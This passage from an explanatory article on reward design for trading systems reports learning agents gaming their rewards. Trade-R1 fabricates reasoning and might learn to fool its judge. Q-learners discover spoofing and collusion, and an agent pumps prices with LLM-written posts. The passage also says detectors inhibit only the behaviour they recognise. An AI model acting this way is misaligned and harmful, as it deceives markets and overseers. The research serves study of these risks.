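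Other designers subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the holding, |q|, or to q². This penalty is zero only when the agent holds nothing. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), which trained market makers on Amazon share data, found that they learned to trade very rarely and that an inventory penalty made this outcome more common. None made a profit on average, so staying out of the market was a sensible way to avoid losses.

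When Lejmi removed the option not to trade, the system offered prices so far from the market that nobody accepted them. Lejmi then replaced the penalty with limits outside the reward, including a cap on holdings and a rule that stopped new trades after a large enough loss. On data from the prediction market Polymarket, the new system offered prices more often and lost less than the *JaxMARL-HFT* design, but still did not make money on average. Lejmi had also changed the system's inputs and available actions, so the improvement may not be due to the limits.

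### The cost of carrying out an order

A system that carries out an order for somebody else has a narrower task, such as buying 600 shares by the end of the day. The usual measure is the *shortfall* against the price when the order arrived, P₀. For a purchase it is

shortfall = Σ Qⱼ(Pⱼ − P₀),

where Qⱼ is the number of shares in each trade and Pⱼ is the price paid. If P₀ is 100 and the system buys 300 shares at 100.10 and 300 at 100.30, the shortfall is 30 + 90 = 120, or 20 cents a share. For a sale the sign is reversed.

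Training a system only to minimise shortfall would reward it for buying nothing when the price rises, so designers add a penalty for any part of the order left unfilled. In the *JaxMARL-HFT* experiments, the system quickly learned to avoid this penalty. It bought much faster than a simple rule that spread the order evenly over time, but still paid slightly less on average. Shortfall also includes price movements that the system did not cause, so judging its skill requires results from many orders.

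### Trading costs as part of the objective

All these measures depend on the designer's assumptions about trading costs. A backtest charges the system whatever cost the designer wrote into the simulation. If that figure is wrong, the profit target is wrong too, and the system cannot detect the error from the backtest.

A common assumption is a flat cost of 0.1% of the value traded. Real costs rise with the size of an order, because a large order uses up the best available prices and moves the market. Abbade and Costa compared the flat cost with a model in which the cost, as a fraction of the value traded, is

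ε + (α/2 + β)σ(x/v).

Here ε is half the spread (0.05% by default), σ is the share's daily volatility, x is the size of the trade and v is the average daily volume. The constants α and β set the trade's lasting and temporary effects on the price. If, for illustration, σ is 2% and both constants are 2, a trade of 0.1% of daily volume costs about 0.06%, and a trade of 10% costs 0.65%. Under the flat assumption both cost 0.1%, so the system gains nothing by trading in smaller amounts.

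Abbade and Costa trained five learning methods on NASDAQ 100 shares and tested them on 2025 prices. The table shows total returns for two of the methods, PPO and TD3, after the researchers tuned each method's settings.

| Task and method | Flat cost | Market-impact model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trading individual shares, PPO | 34% | 25% |
| Trading individual shares, TD3 | 24% | 30% |
| Setting portfolio weights, PPO | 31% | 28% |
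| Setting portfolio weights, TD3 | 26% | 32% |

When setting portfolio weights, TD3 was the worst of the five methods under the flat cost and the best under the impact model, so a developer would have reached opposite conclusions about it depending on the cost model. These results come from a single year. Each system's return also apparently includes the costs of its own model, so the figures reflect both changes in behaviour and changes in the costs charged.

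The change in behaviour is clearer in an untuned version of TD3 that traded individual shares. Under the flat cost, it traded 19% of its portfolio a day and paid about $200,000 a day in costs. Under the impact model, it traded 1% a day and paid $8,000 a day. Its total return fell from 22% to 18%, but its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.8 to 0.9.

Many researchers don't report what they assumed about trading costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading systems built on language models and found explicit trading costs in only 47.

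### Whose goal profit stands for

A reward that measures profit perfectly may be just what a trading firm risking its own money wants, but the firm's clients can want something else. Suppose strategies A and B are funds with almost the same compounded return over four months. A client who joined after the first month would have gained 4.1% in A but lost 5.2% in B. A broker's profit can also conflict directly with a client's interest in keeping shortfall low, since a broker who sells its own shares to the client at a higher price increases both its profit and the client's shortfall.

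Goals can conflict within a firm as well. Lejmi split a market maker into two learners, one that offered prices and earned the spread, and one that managed the resulting holdings and bore any losses on them. The first learner could then profit from trades with better-informed traders while the second took the losses. Lejmi therefore gave each learner a share of their joint profit, much like OpenAI Five's team spirit setting. The split performed poorly without such changes to the rewards.

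The public has no share in the profit, but it may benefit from what traders do to earn it. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes how a market of self-interested traders can produce useful prices. The argument has five steps:

1. An asset has a fair price, which reflects all the available information about it.
2. Some traders can find information that the market price doesn't yet reflect.
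3. To profit from it, they buy when the price is below the fair price and sell when it is above.
4. Their orders push the price towards the fair price, and traders who judge well attract more money to trade with.
5. Businesses and households make better decisions when prices are accurate, and can pass on risks more easily when there are traders willing to take them.

If a share is worth 110 and trades at 100, a trader who knows this can keep buying profitably until the price reaches 110. Profit is then a good proxy for the public's goal of accurate prices, even though the trader doesn't care about that goal.

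But a trader can also profit by predicting other investors' trades, which Hall calls flow-analysis trading. Suppose the same trader expects a fund to be forced to sell, which will push the price from 100 down to 90. The trader can sell at 100 and buy back at 90. This earns 10 a share, as much as buying at 100 and waiting for 110, but the initial sale pushes the price further from 110. A reward based on profit doesn't distinguish between this and trading on value. A learning system might earn most when markets are unstable and so learn to make shocks worse. The argument also depends on traders competing and trading honestly, and some can earn more by colluding or manipulating prices.

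Models that make prices more accurate on ordinary days may also make markets less stable. Hall expects money to flow to whichever models perform best, until many traders rely on similar ones. If those models share an error, or all sell at the same signal, nobody is left to trade against them. Hall compares this to the hedge fund LTCM, which almost collapsed in 1998 after many firms had tried to copy its highly regarded methods. In the speech, Hall presents these dangers as a thought experiment about future trading systems. He said in May 2024 that they did not describe anything then visible in the market.

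## Raising measured profit through hidden risk or luck

A trading system can show a high profit, a high Sharpe ratio and no drawdowns, and still lose money on average. It may be exposed to a rare loss that hasn't happened yet, or it may be the luckiest of the many systems its developers tried.

### Losses too rare to appear in the record

Suppose a strategy gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses everything in the other. Its average monthly return is

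0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 100% = −0.01%,

so its owner would do slightly better by holding cash. The chance of getting through three years without the loss is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%. Even over ten years it is 30%.

Suppose a strategy gains 1% every month until it loses everything. If the record stops before the loss, the standard deviation of returns is zero, the Sharpe ratio is infinite, and a penalty for drawdowns never applies. A system trained on that record to maximise the logarithm of its wealth would stake all its money on the strategy. It would never do so if its data included the loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

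Choosing among backtests makes the problem worse. If a developer tries ten independent strategies of this kind on three years of prices, about seven will have a perfect record and rank above any sound strategy that had one bad month.

Collecting more data improves estimates of rare events only slowly. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) considers an event with a 5% chance of happening each year. Estimating that chance with a standard error of one percentage point requires 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years of data. Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy investors, have far shorter records. Few databases keep the histories of funds that have closed, so the worst losses are often missing from the data.

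### Selling insurance against a crash

Lo invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners to illustrate such a strategy with real prices. Each month from 1992 to 1999, the fund sold put options on the S&P 500 index of US shares. A put pays its holder the amount by which the index ends below a stated level, so the fund was selling crash insurance, as LJM did. In December 1991, for example, with the index at 387, the fund sold puts with a level of 360 for $4.625 per unit of the index. If the index had ended at 330, the fund would have owed $30 for every $4.625 it collected.

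| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The risk showed briefly in August and September 1998, when the fund lost 32% and the index 14%. But the fund gained 27% in October and 23% in November and finished the year up 87%, so its annual figures show no losing year. Lo measured each month from one option expiry date to the next, and the index never fell by as much as 10% in any of those months, although it had fallen by about 20% in one day in October 1987, before the period began.

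Lo doesn't object to the risk itself. Insurers that cover catastrophes take similar risks, but they know the possible losses and hold reserves against them. An investor who sees only the fund's Sharpe ratio would probably put too much money into it.

Seeing the fund's holdings might not help either. Lo describes another imaginary fund that trades only shares and borrows to pay for them. It buys more of a share as the price falls and sells as the price rises, which reproduces the payoff from selling a put. In one week the share falls from 40.25 to 36.50 and the fund's holding rises from 5,850 shares to 33,013. Across 500 companies, these trades would look like ordinary buying of underpriced shares. A learning system that can trade only shares could therefore, in effect, sell crash insurance without its designers noticing.

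### The highest Sharpe ratio without skill

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which portfolio has the highest possible Sharpe ratio for a manager who knows nothing that the market doesn't. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and qᵢ the price of a contract that pays $1 if that outcome occurs, ignoring interest. The portfolio's return above the risk-free rate in outcome i should be

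xᵢ = m + g(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ), with g = m / (Σqᵢ²/pᵢ − 1),

where m is the average excess return that the manager wants. The portfolio takes its losses in the outcomes that other investors will pay the most to insure against.

In an invented example, a year is good with probability 60%, dull with probability 30% and a crash with probability 10%. A contract that pays $1 only in a good year costs 34.4 cents, and the equivalent contracts for a dull year and a crash cost 39.1 and 26.5 cents. The crash contract costs more than twice its average payout of 10 cents because people will pay extra for protection in bad times. With m set to the market's average of 11%, the formula gives the returns in the right-hand column. The last two rows use a different measure, which Goetzmann and his co-authors published later.

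| | Market | Portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good year | +25% | +22.5% |
| Dull year | −5% | +2.8% |
| Crash | −25% | −33.3% |
| Sharpe ratio, crashes included | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Sharpe ratio, record without a crash | 1.06 | 1.72 |
| Manipulation-proof score, crashes included | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Manipulation-proof score, record without a crash | 11.4% | 13.7% |

The portfolio gives up some of the gain in good years and accepts a larger loss in a crash in exchange for a small profit in dull years. If crashes appear in the record at their expected rate, this barely raises the Sharpe ratio. But about 35% of ten-year records contain no crash, and in those the portfolio never has a losing year and looks far better than the market.

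Something like this seems to have happened to the Art Institute of Chicago, which lost nearly $43 million in a hedge fund run by the Dallas firm Integral Investment Management. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the firm's manager had boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. The fund had apparently sold puts on US share indices, and the museum had heard that it could lose money only if the underlying shares fell by more than 30%.

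The Sharpe ratio also understates real skill because it penalises unusually large gains. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who always know which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the next year. Between 1981 and 1999, buying the better half and betting against the worse half would have earned about 64% a year in a typical industry, with no losing years. Yet a fund that divided its money equally among these analysts would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26.

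A manager can also raise the ratio without any view about which investments are good, by changing how much risk they take partway through the measurement period. Rácz (2019) explains in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* that after a lucky start, a manager can lock in the result by moving everything into safe assets. According to Goetzmann and colleagues, the best way to raise the ratio after a poor start is to borrow and take more risk.

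### A measure that resists manipulation

Goetzmann and the same three co-authors proposed a replacement in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). A manager without special information should not be able to expect a higher score by departing from the market portfolio. The measure that meets this condition, as Rácz sets it out, is

Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[(1/T) Σ ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1−ρ)],

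where rₜ is the fund's return in period t, fₜ is the risk-free return, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The number ρ, usually between 2 and 4, sets how heavily losses count. The result is a yearly percentage. A fund with Θ = 5% is as good, for an investor with that attitude to risk, as a safe asset that pays about 5% a year more than the risk-free rate.

In the three-outcome example, where ρ is 3, the measure ranks the market above the engineered portfolio (5.6% against 4.8%), while the Sharpe ratio ranks it below. The measure may also suit a learning system better because it is a sum with one term for each period. A designer can use each term as the reward for that step, without the approximations that the Sharpe ratio needs.

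But the measure still uses only past returns. In a record without a crash, it also scores the engineered portfolio higher, at 13.7% against 11.4%. With a risk-free rate of zero, the strategy that gains 1% a month scores 11.9% a year until the month it loses everything, when its score drops to minus infinity. The guarantee applies to a manager's average score over all possible outcomes, including those that a short record misses.

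It also depends on honest reporting. Under the formula, a fund can raise its score by smoothing the returns it reports, although Rácz writes that it can't. Suppose a fund gains 20% one month and loses 10% the next. With ρ = 3 and an interest rate of zero, its score is about 1.8% a month. If it reports 3.9% for both months, which leaves investors with the same final wealth, its score rises to 3.8%.

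Since very smooth returns are suspicious in themselves, Brown and others derived a *doubt ratio* from the measure in 2010. It is roughly

2 × (average excess return) / (variance of excess returns) + 1,

and a very high value suggests that somebody has manipulated the record. Rácz reports that 34 of the 1,710 hedge funds they studied had ratios significantly above 150, and that other statistical tests also flagged 80% of the 34. The ratio would catch the strategy that gains exactly 1% a month, since the variance of its returns is zero. It would miss Capital Decimation Partners, whose ratio is at most about 23, close to that of the S&P 500 itself.

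Investors who rely on the usual measures seem to pick funds with doubtful records. González, Papageorgiou and Skinner (2016), in *Persistent Doubt*, found that hedge funds with top Sharpe ratios kept outperforming average ones but also had persistently doubtful records. When they ranked funds by a version of the manipulation-proof measure instead, the outperformance was smaller and less persistent.

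### Why fees don't separate skill from imitation

A typical hedge fund charges 2% of its assets each year, plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. The 20% is supposed to attract skilled managers. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, proved that managers without skill can capture much of it, and that no payment scheme based only on past returns will keep them out while attracting skilled ones. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), shows how an unskilled manager with $100 million can appear to beat safe bonds by 10%:

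1. Choose an event with a 1 in 11 chance of happening, such as a fall in the share index below a certain level.
2. Sell options that pay out $110 million in total if the event happens. Their fair price is $10 million.
3. Put all $110 million into safe bonds, so that the fund can pay the buyers in full.
4. If the event doesn't happen, report a return 10% above the bonds. If it does, the buyers take everything.

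The imitator can repeat this every year and has a 39% chance of lasting ten years. Until the fund fails, its returns are identical to those of a skilled manager who earns an extra 10% every year, so the imitator collects the same fees and attracts the same new money. If safe bonds pay 5%, the imitator's fees over ten years average more than $40 million, though the trades add nothing to the investors' expected return.

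The proof assumes that investors can't see the fund's positions, that somebody will buy the options at a fair price, and that the imitator cares only about average earnings. The last assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because a cautious imitator could spread the risk across several funds with independent bets. The argument also doesn't require dishonesty. Foster and Young point out that investors lose just as much to a manager who sincerely mistakes a run of luck for skill. Training a trading system on a fund's fees rather than its clients' returns would give it the same incentive as the imitator.

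Foster and Young also tested the usual remedies. Many contracts have a *high-water mark*, so the manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. The imitator's fund rises every year until it fails, so this rule never reduces the bonus. Making managers keep their own money in the fund doesn't deter the imitator, who loses nothing on average by selling options at a fair price.

Another remedy is to hold back the bonus for ten years. If the fund lasts that long, the bonus comes to about $43 million, but it averages $17 million once the chance of failure is included. The working paper gives $43 million as the average, apparently by leaving that chance out. The yearly 2% fee adds about $24 million, so the imitator earns almost as much as before.

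Penalties that deter imitators also deter skilled managers. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million, which the investors keep if the fund fails. A skilled manager could have earned an extra 10% on that money elsewhere, so will accept the terms only if the fee is more than $1 million a year. An imitator loses the deposit one year in 11 and collects the fee in the other ten, so any fee above $1 million attracts the imitator too.

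Matsushima (2010), in *Incentives in Hedge Funds*, showed that this exact balance depends on there being no capital gains tax. With a 20% tax, the skilled manager gives up only $800,000 after tax by leaving $10 million on deposit. The imitator has no investment gains to tax and still needs $1 million. Ignoring tax on the fee and the cost of the manager's effort, a $900,000 fee therefore attracts only the skilled manager. In Matsushima's model, the best fee after tax makes the manager share losses as well as gains.

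A failed fund can score minus infinity on a performance measure, but a manager can't lose more under a contract than they have. This is probably why Foster and Young's result holds for contracts even though, as they note, some performance measures can't be manipulated.

In practice, hedge fund fees reward performance poorly. Bendavid, Birru and Rossi, in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied 22 years of data and found that funds took about 50% of their combined gains in performance fees, although the average contract specified about 20%. If one fund gains $100 million and another loses $100 million, their investors have earned nothing overall but still owe $20 million at a 20% fee. A fund's fees also had little connection with its lifetime performance. Bendavid and colleagues attribute this to one-sided contracts, investors who chase recent returns, and funds that close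 after losses. These causes would operate even if no manager imitated another.

### The best of many backtests

A strategy can also have an impressive record by luck, and selecting the best of many strategies inflates the record by a predictable amount. If a strategy has no skill, its annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y. The best ratio among N independent strategies without skill therefore averages about the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, divided by √y.

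| Worthless strategies tried | Average best ratio over 1 year | Average best ratio over 5 years | Years of data needed to bring the average best down to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 10.5 |

Lo makes the same calculation for funds. The best of 30 funds without skill has a ratio of 2.04 on average, and between 1.2 and 3.1 in 95% of cases. An investor who looks only at the top fund will nearly always see what looks like skill.

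The last column of the table shows the *minimum backtest length*, which David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and two co-authors introduced in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014). They calculated that with five years of data, a developer who tries only about 45 independent variants of a worthless strategy can expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of 1. A program can try that many in minutes. A backtest that meets the minimum length still doesn't prove skill, because the expected ratio of the best worthless variant at that length is 1.

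Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). It compares the observed ratio S with S₀, the best ratio that luck alone should produce after N attempts:

DSR = Φ[(S − S₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − aS + (b − 1)S²/4)].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, T is the number of returns, and S and S₀ are ratios per period. The skewness a is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis b is above 3 if extreme returns are more common than under a normal distribution. A result close to 1 means luck is an unlikely explanation.

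Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of normally distributed monthly returns. If the developer tried only this strategy, its deflated Sharpe ratio is above 0.99. If it was the best of 100 strategies tried, the deflated ratio falls to 0.79. It falls further, to 0.71, if the returns instead have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10.

The correction depends on an accurate count of attempts, but developers often discard failed variants without recording them, and N similar variants count as fewer than N independent trials. Counting is even harder for a learning system, because training adjusts a policy thousands or millions of times and nobody can say how many strategies it has compared. The skewness also has to be estimated from the trading record, so if the record doesn't yet include a crash, the correction treats a strategy that sells crash insurance much like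 any other strategy with steady gains.

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), by Thomas Wiecki and colleagues, compared backtests with later results for 888 strategies written on Quantopian, an online platform for building and testing trading programs. Each strategy had at least six months of data from after its creation. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and the largest drawdown were better predictors. The more backtests a developer had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest.

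The weak correlation could reflect chance as well as overfitting. Over six months, chance alone moves an annual Sharpe ratio by about 1.4 either way, so even a good predictor would have looked poor. The link between the shortfall and the number of backtests is better evidence of overfitting, because noise in the later results would not by itself make the shortfall larger for the strategies that developers had tested most.

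### Trade-R1: a language model trained on returns

Language models can pick shares and explain their choices, so a designer can check the explanation as well as the profit. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. For each trading day, the model received a summary of news and market data, along with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends. It wrote out its reasoning and chose a few shares. The reward r was the return on those shares over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies.

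Sun and colleagues trained the model on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025, then tested it on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025. Training on r alone raised its return on Chinese shares from 32.6% to 37.6%, but lowered that on US shares from 16.9% to 12.6%.

The reasoning also got worse. A score for how well the evidence, reasoning and choice of shares fitted together fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on Chinese data, and the measured hallucination rate rose from 2% to 23%. Sun and colleagues think the model had memorised shares that rose during the training year and was making up reasons for choosing them. The drop on US shares fits this explanation, since memorising Chinese shares wouldn't help there, but they didn't test for memorisation directly.

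Their remedy was to have another language model judge the reasoning during training. The input for one day was about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too long for a judge to check reliably. The program therefore first found the passages that mentioned each chosen share and kept the most relevant ones. The judge then scored three things from 0 to 1:

- whether the evidence supports the reasoning
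- whether the choice of shares follows from the reasoning
- whether the evidence supports the choice of shares

The average of the three is s. When the judge read the full text instead, the trained model earned only 26.5% on Chinese shares, and its average s was 0.81 rather than 0.97.

Multiplying the return by s, the score for reasoning quality, gives the model an incentive to argue badly when the chosen shares lose money. If they lose 4%, good reasoning with s = 1 earns −4, while nonsense with s = 0 earns 0. In a test of this reward, the average s was 0.71 for profitable choices and 0.58 for losing ones.

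Sun and colleagues tried two alternatives. One adds a fixed bonus, so the reward is r + 2s. The other scales the return:

reward = r(0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r(2 − s) otherwise.

With the scaled version, a gain of 4% earns 6 with perfect reasoning and 2 with none, and a loss of 4% earns −4 with perfect reasoning and −8 with none. Better reasoning therefore earns more whether the return is a gain or a loss. The table shows averages for the test period, with standard deviations after the returns.

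| | Before training | Return only | Fixed bonus | Scaled return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return on Chinese shares | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 37.8% ± 1.7 |
| Reasoning score, Chinese shares | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Return on US shares | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 15.3% ± 4.3 |
| Reasoning score, US shares | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

On Chinese shares, both alternatives kept the extra profit and restored the reasoning score. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because training rewarded the score directly. The score also measures only whether the explanation fits the evidence and the choice, so a model could score well by picking a winner it remembered and then finding a favourable news item about it.

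The US results are a better test, and they are much weaker. The scaled reward gave a higher return than training on r alone, but with five training runs and a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the difference could easily be chance. Compared with the model before training, the average return was still lower, the reasoning score was about the same, and the hallucination rate was slightly higher (8% against 7%). At best, the check prevented most of the damage caused by training on returns alone.

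The test also lasted only four months, and share prices rose strongly in both countries during that time. The CSI 300 had a Sharpe ratio of 3.3, higher than any of the four versions of the model achieved on Chinese shares. Its largest drawdown was 4%, compared with 10% to 12% for the four versions. The S&P 500 also had a higher Sharpe ratio than all four versions had on US shares. Some of the model's extra return therefore probably came from taking more risk.

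The scaled reward may encourage risk-taking. When the reasoning is perfect, gains are multiplied by 1.5 and losses are unchanged, so a choice that is equally likely to gain or lose 4% has an average reward of (6 − 4)/2 = +1, while a safe choice that matches the index has a reward of zero. A hedge fund's 20% bonus has a similar bias. The scaled version had the deepest drawdown on Chinese shares, at 12.0%, but the drawdown was almost the same with the fixed bonus, which doesn't have this bias.

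Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed point to save computing time. They acknowledge that a model trained for longer might learn to fool the judge.

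## Profit gained by manipulating prices or softening competition

A trading system can also profit by changing the market instead of predicting it, without relying on luck or hidden risk. It can do this once its orders are large enough to move prices, an effect known as market impact.

Suppose a trader buys four blocks of shares one after another, starting at a price of 100, and each purchase raises the price by 1. If each block costs the average of the prices before and after the purchase, the four cost 408, and the price ends at 104. The trader then sells all four at once. If price impact is proportional to order size, the sale pushes the price back to 100 and brings in 102 a block, or 408, so the trader makes nothing. If impact grows only with the square root of order size, the sale lowers the price by 2 instead of 4. The trader then receives 103 a block, or 412, for a profit of 4 without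 any view on what the shares are worth.

Finance researchers call it dynamic arbitrage when a trader buys and sells, ends up holding nothing, and still expects a profit purely from the way prices react to the trades. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained a learning system in a simulated market with non-linear price impact, and it found such strategies without a model of how prices respond. The simulated market kept reacting in the same way, but real traders might notice the pattern and stop trading on those terms.

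A poorly designed reward can create a similar incentive even when no arbitrage exists. Suppose a system holds 1,000 shares and its reward is the change in its marked-to-market wealth. If buying 10 more raises the price by 0.10, its existing holding gains 100 on paper. The gain disappears when the system sells, but the system keeps the reward if training episodes end before it has to sell.

### Spoofing

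A spoofer places orders that it intends to cancel before anyone trades with them, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a learning system would discover this by itself. He first wrote a program that spoofed deliberately:

1. Buy some shares.
2. Place bids slightly below the best current bid, so that demand looks strong.
3. Wait for other traders to raise their prices in response.
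4. Keep moving the bids so that they stay close to the best one but nobody trades with them.
5. Sell the shares and cancel the bids.

The simulated market had 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation and 500 who traded when the price differed from their valuation. It also had ten fast traders, who were the spoofer's direct victims because they predicted short-term price moves from the order book, the list of unfilled orders.

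Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning trader. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation and updates the estimate after each action. The trader could buy at once, bid below the market, refresh its bids, cancel them, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. It learned to spoof, and with most order sizes it earned more than the spoofing program it replaced.

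To discourage this, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from a trader's last 20 actions. Their order matters because buying, bidding, selling and then cancelling the bids looks like spoofing, while the same actions in another order can be innocent. On about 520,000 test sequences, the detector raised 36 false alarms and missed one of roughly 17,000 spoofing sequences. But every spoofing example came from a variant of the same hand-written strategy, so the test shows little about how well the detector would recognise a different one.

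The detector gives a score Θ between 0 and 1. In one version of the training, Byrd used it to shrink the reward from profitable trades:

r′ = r(1 − Θ).

A gain of $100 with a score of 0.9 thus earns a reward of only 10. Losses stay as they are, which avoids the problem that Sun and colleagues found when they multiplied losses by a quality score and so made bad reasoning pay. In the other version, the trader's reward is unchanged, but the detector alters its choice of action. The probability of choosing action a is proportional to

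exp[Q(a)(1 − Θ(a))],

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value and Θ(a) is the score the trader would get after taking it. This makes spoofing less likely as long as Q(a) is positive. If Q(a) is negative, multiplying it by a small number brings it closer to zero and makes the action more likely, so the formula needs positive estimates to work properly.

| Trader | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average daily result of the order-book traders |
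| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| All actions, profit only | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| All actions, reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| All actions, altered choice | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the detector let the trader earn a good profit without spoofing, but the last column leaves room for doubt. The guided traders earned about 50 times as much as the restricted one, and the order-book traders' losses were nearly 50 times as large. Some of the extra profit may come from honest use of the extra actions, but the guided traders may also have misled the order-book traders in ways that the detector did not recognise. Byrd accepts that this kind of guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the detector can identify.

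### Losing on trades to move a benchmark

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an average price or interest rate, used to calculate payments on contracts. Someone who holds such a contract can profit by moving the benchmark, even if the trades that move it lose money.

Suppose a trader has a contract that pays $10,000 for every $1 rise in a share's average price for the day. Other people trade 900 shares at $100, which is what the share is worth. The trader buys 100 more at $110, which raises the average to $101. The trader loses $1,000 on the shares and gains $10,000 on the contract.

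*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* simulates a trader who manipulates a benchmark by systematically adjusting the prices it offers. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) compares simple manipulators of this type with ones trained by deep reinforcement learning. In its simulations, the manipulator did worse on its trades but gained significantly more from the benchmark.

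The manipulator and the other traders in the market were better off overall, at the expense of outsiders with the opposite interest in the benchmark. In the example, the people who sold at $110 gain $1,000, the manipulator gains $9,000 after its trading loss, and whoever owes the payment on the contract loses $10,000. A regulator who measured only the welfare of people trading the share would see an improvement.

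A system rewarded only for its profit on the shares would have no reason to buy at $110. Adding the contract to the reward gives the system that reason, while also making the reward a complete measure of the owner's wealth. Improving a proxy for the owner's goal can therefore make the system act against other people's goals.

### A trader that writes its own news

A pump-and-dump scheme raises a share's price through false or exaggerated claims so that the schemer can sell at a profit. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learning system the means to do something similar. He replayed real Nasdaq orders through a simulated exchange and had a small language model write social media posts about them. About once a minute, another program read a sample of the posts, classified each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the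 direction of the prevailing sentiment.

The learning system acted about twice as often. Each time, it chose one number for how many shares to buy or sell and another for how positive or negative its sentiment about the share should be. A language model turned the sentiment number into a post, which joined the feed. The reward was the percentage change in the value of the system's portfolio, so it did not depend on whether the posts were true. In one example, after the system chose a very positive sentiment, the language model described both the sell and buy orders as good news for Apple.

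Byrd reports that the system learned to increase its reward by manipulating the mood of its posts. It had no equally reliable way to profit from prediction. In separate tests without posts, it made money on average for all nine securities on its training data, but lost money on five of them later in the same day.

The trader that read the posts was easy to mislead because it followed the sentiment of the feed without checking whether earlier posts had been right. Real investors may learn to ignore an account that keeps misleading them, though Byrd points out that retail traders on some forums commonly trade on recent sentiment.

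These experiments are better evidence of unprompted manipulation than simulations that reward it directly. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), for example, models manipulation by rewarding traders for following price trends and for trading often. Such a simulation may help researchers study the effects of manipulation, but it doesn't show that rewarding profit alone would lead traders to manipulate the market.

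### Why trading less can pay more

Manipulators profit by misleading other traders. Traders with the same information can also profit by competing less with one another. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 12 more than the market expects, and each share they order raises the price by 1. Their profit per share is then 12 minus the total number of shares they order.

| Orders | Rise in price | Profit of trader A | Profit of trader B |
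| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both order 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Both order 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| A orders 4.5, B orders 3 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

If each trader takes the other's order as given, both order 4. This is the competitive result, or Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing only its own order. In a cartel, they would order 3 each, earning 18 each. But either could then earn 20.25 for one period by ordering 4.5 while the other still ordered 3.

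The threat of punishment can keep the cartel together. If B responds to cheating by ordering 4 for a while, and A's best reply is also 4, A earns 2 less per period than in the cartel. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, one period of punishment costs A 1.9, less than the 2.25 it gained by cheating. Two periods cost A 3.7, which exceeds the gain, so the threat of a two-period punishment makes cheating unprofitable.

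But each trader sees only the price, which other people's random orders also move. A rise of 7.5 instead of 6 is good evidence of cheating if those orders typically move the price by 0.1, but hardly any evidence if they typically move it by 10.

### Learning to collude from profit alone

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning traders into a simulated market to see whether they would reach such an arrangement without communicating. Each period has six steps:

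1. A short-lived asset gets a random value, which the two learning traders know.
2. Each learning trader chooses one of 15 order sizes, without seeing the other's choice.
3. Noise traders, who have no information about the asset, place a random order.
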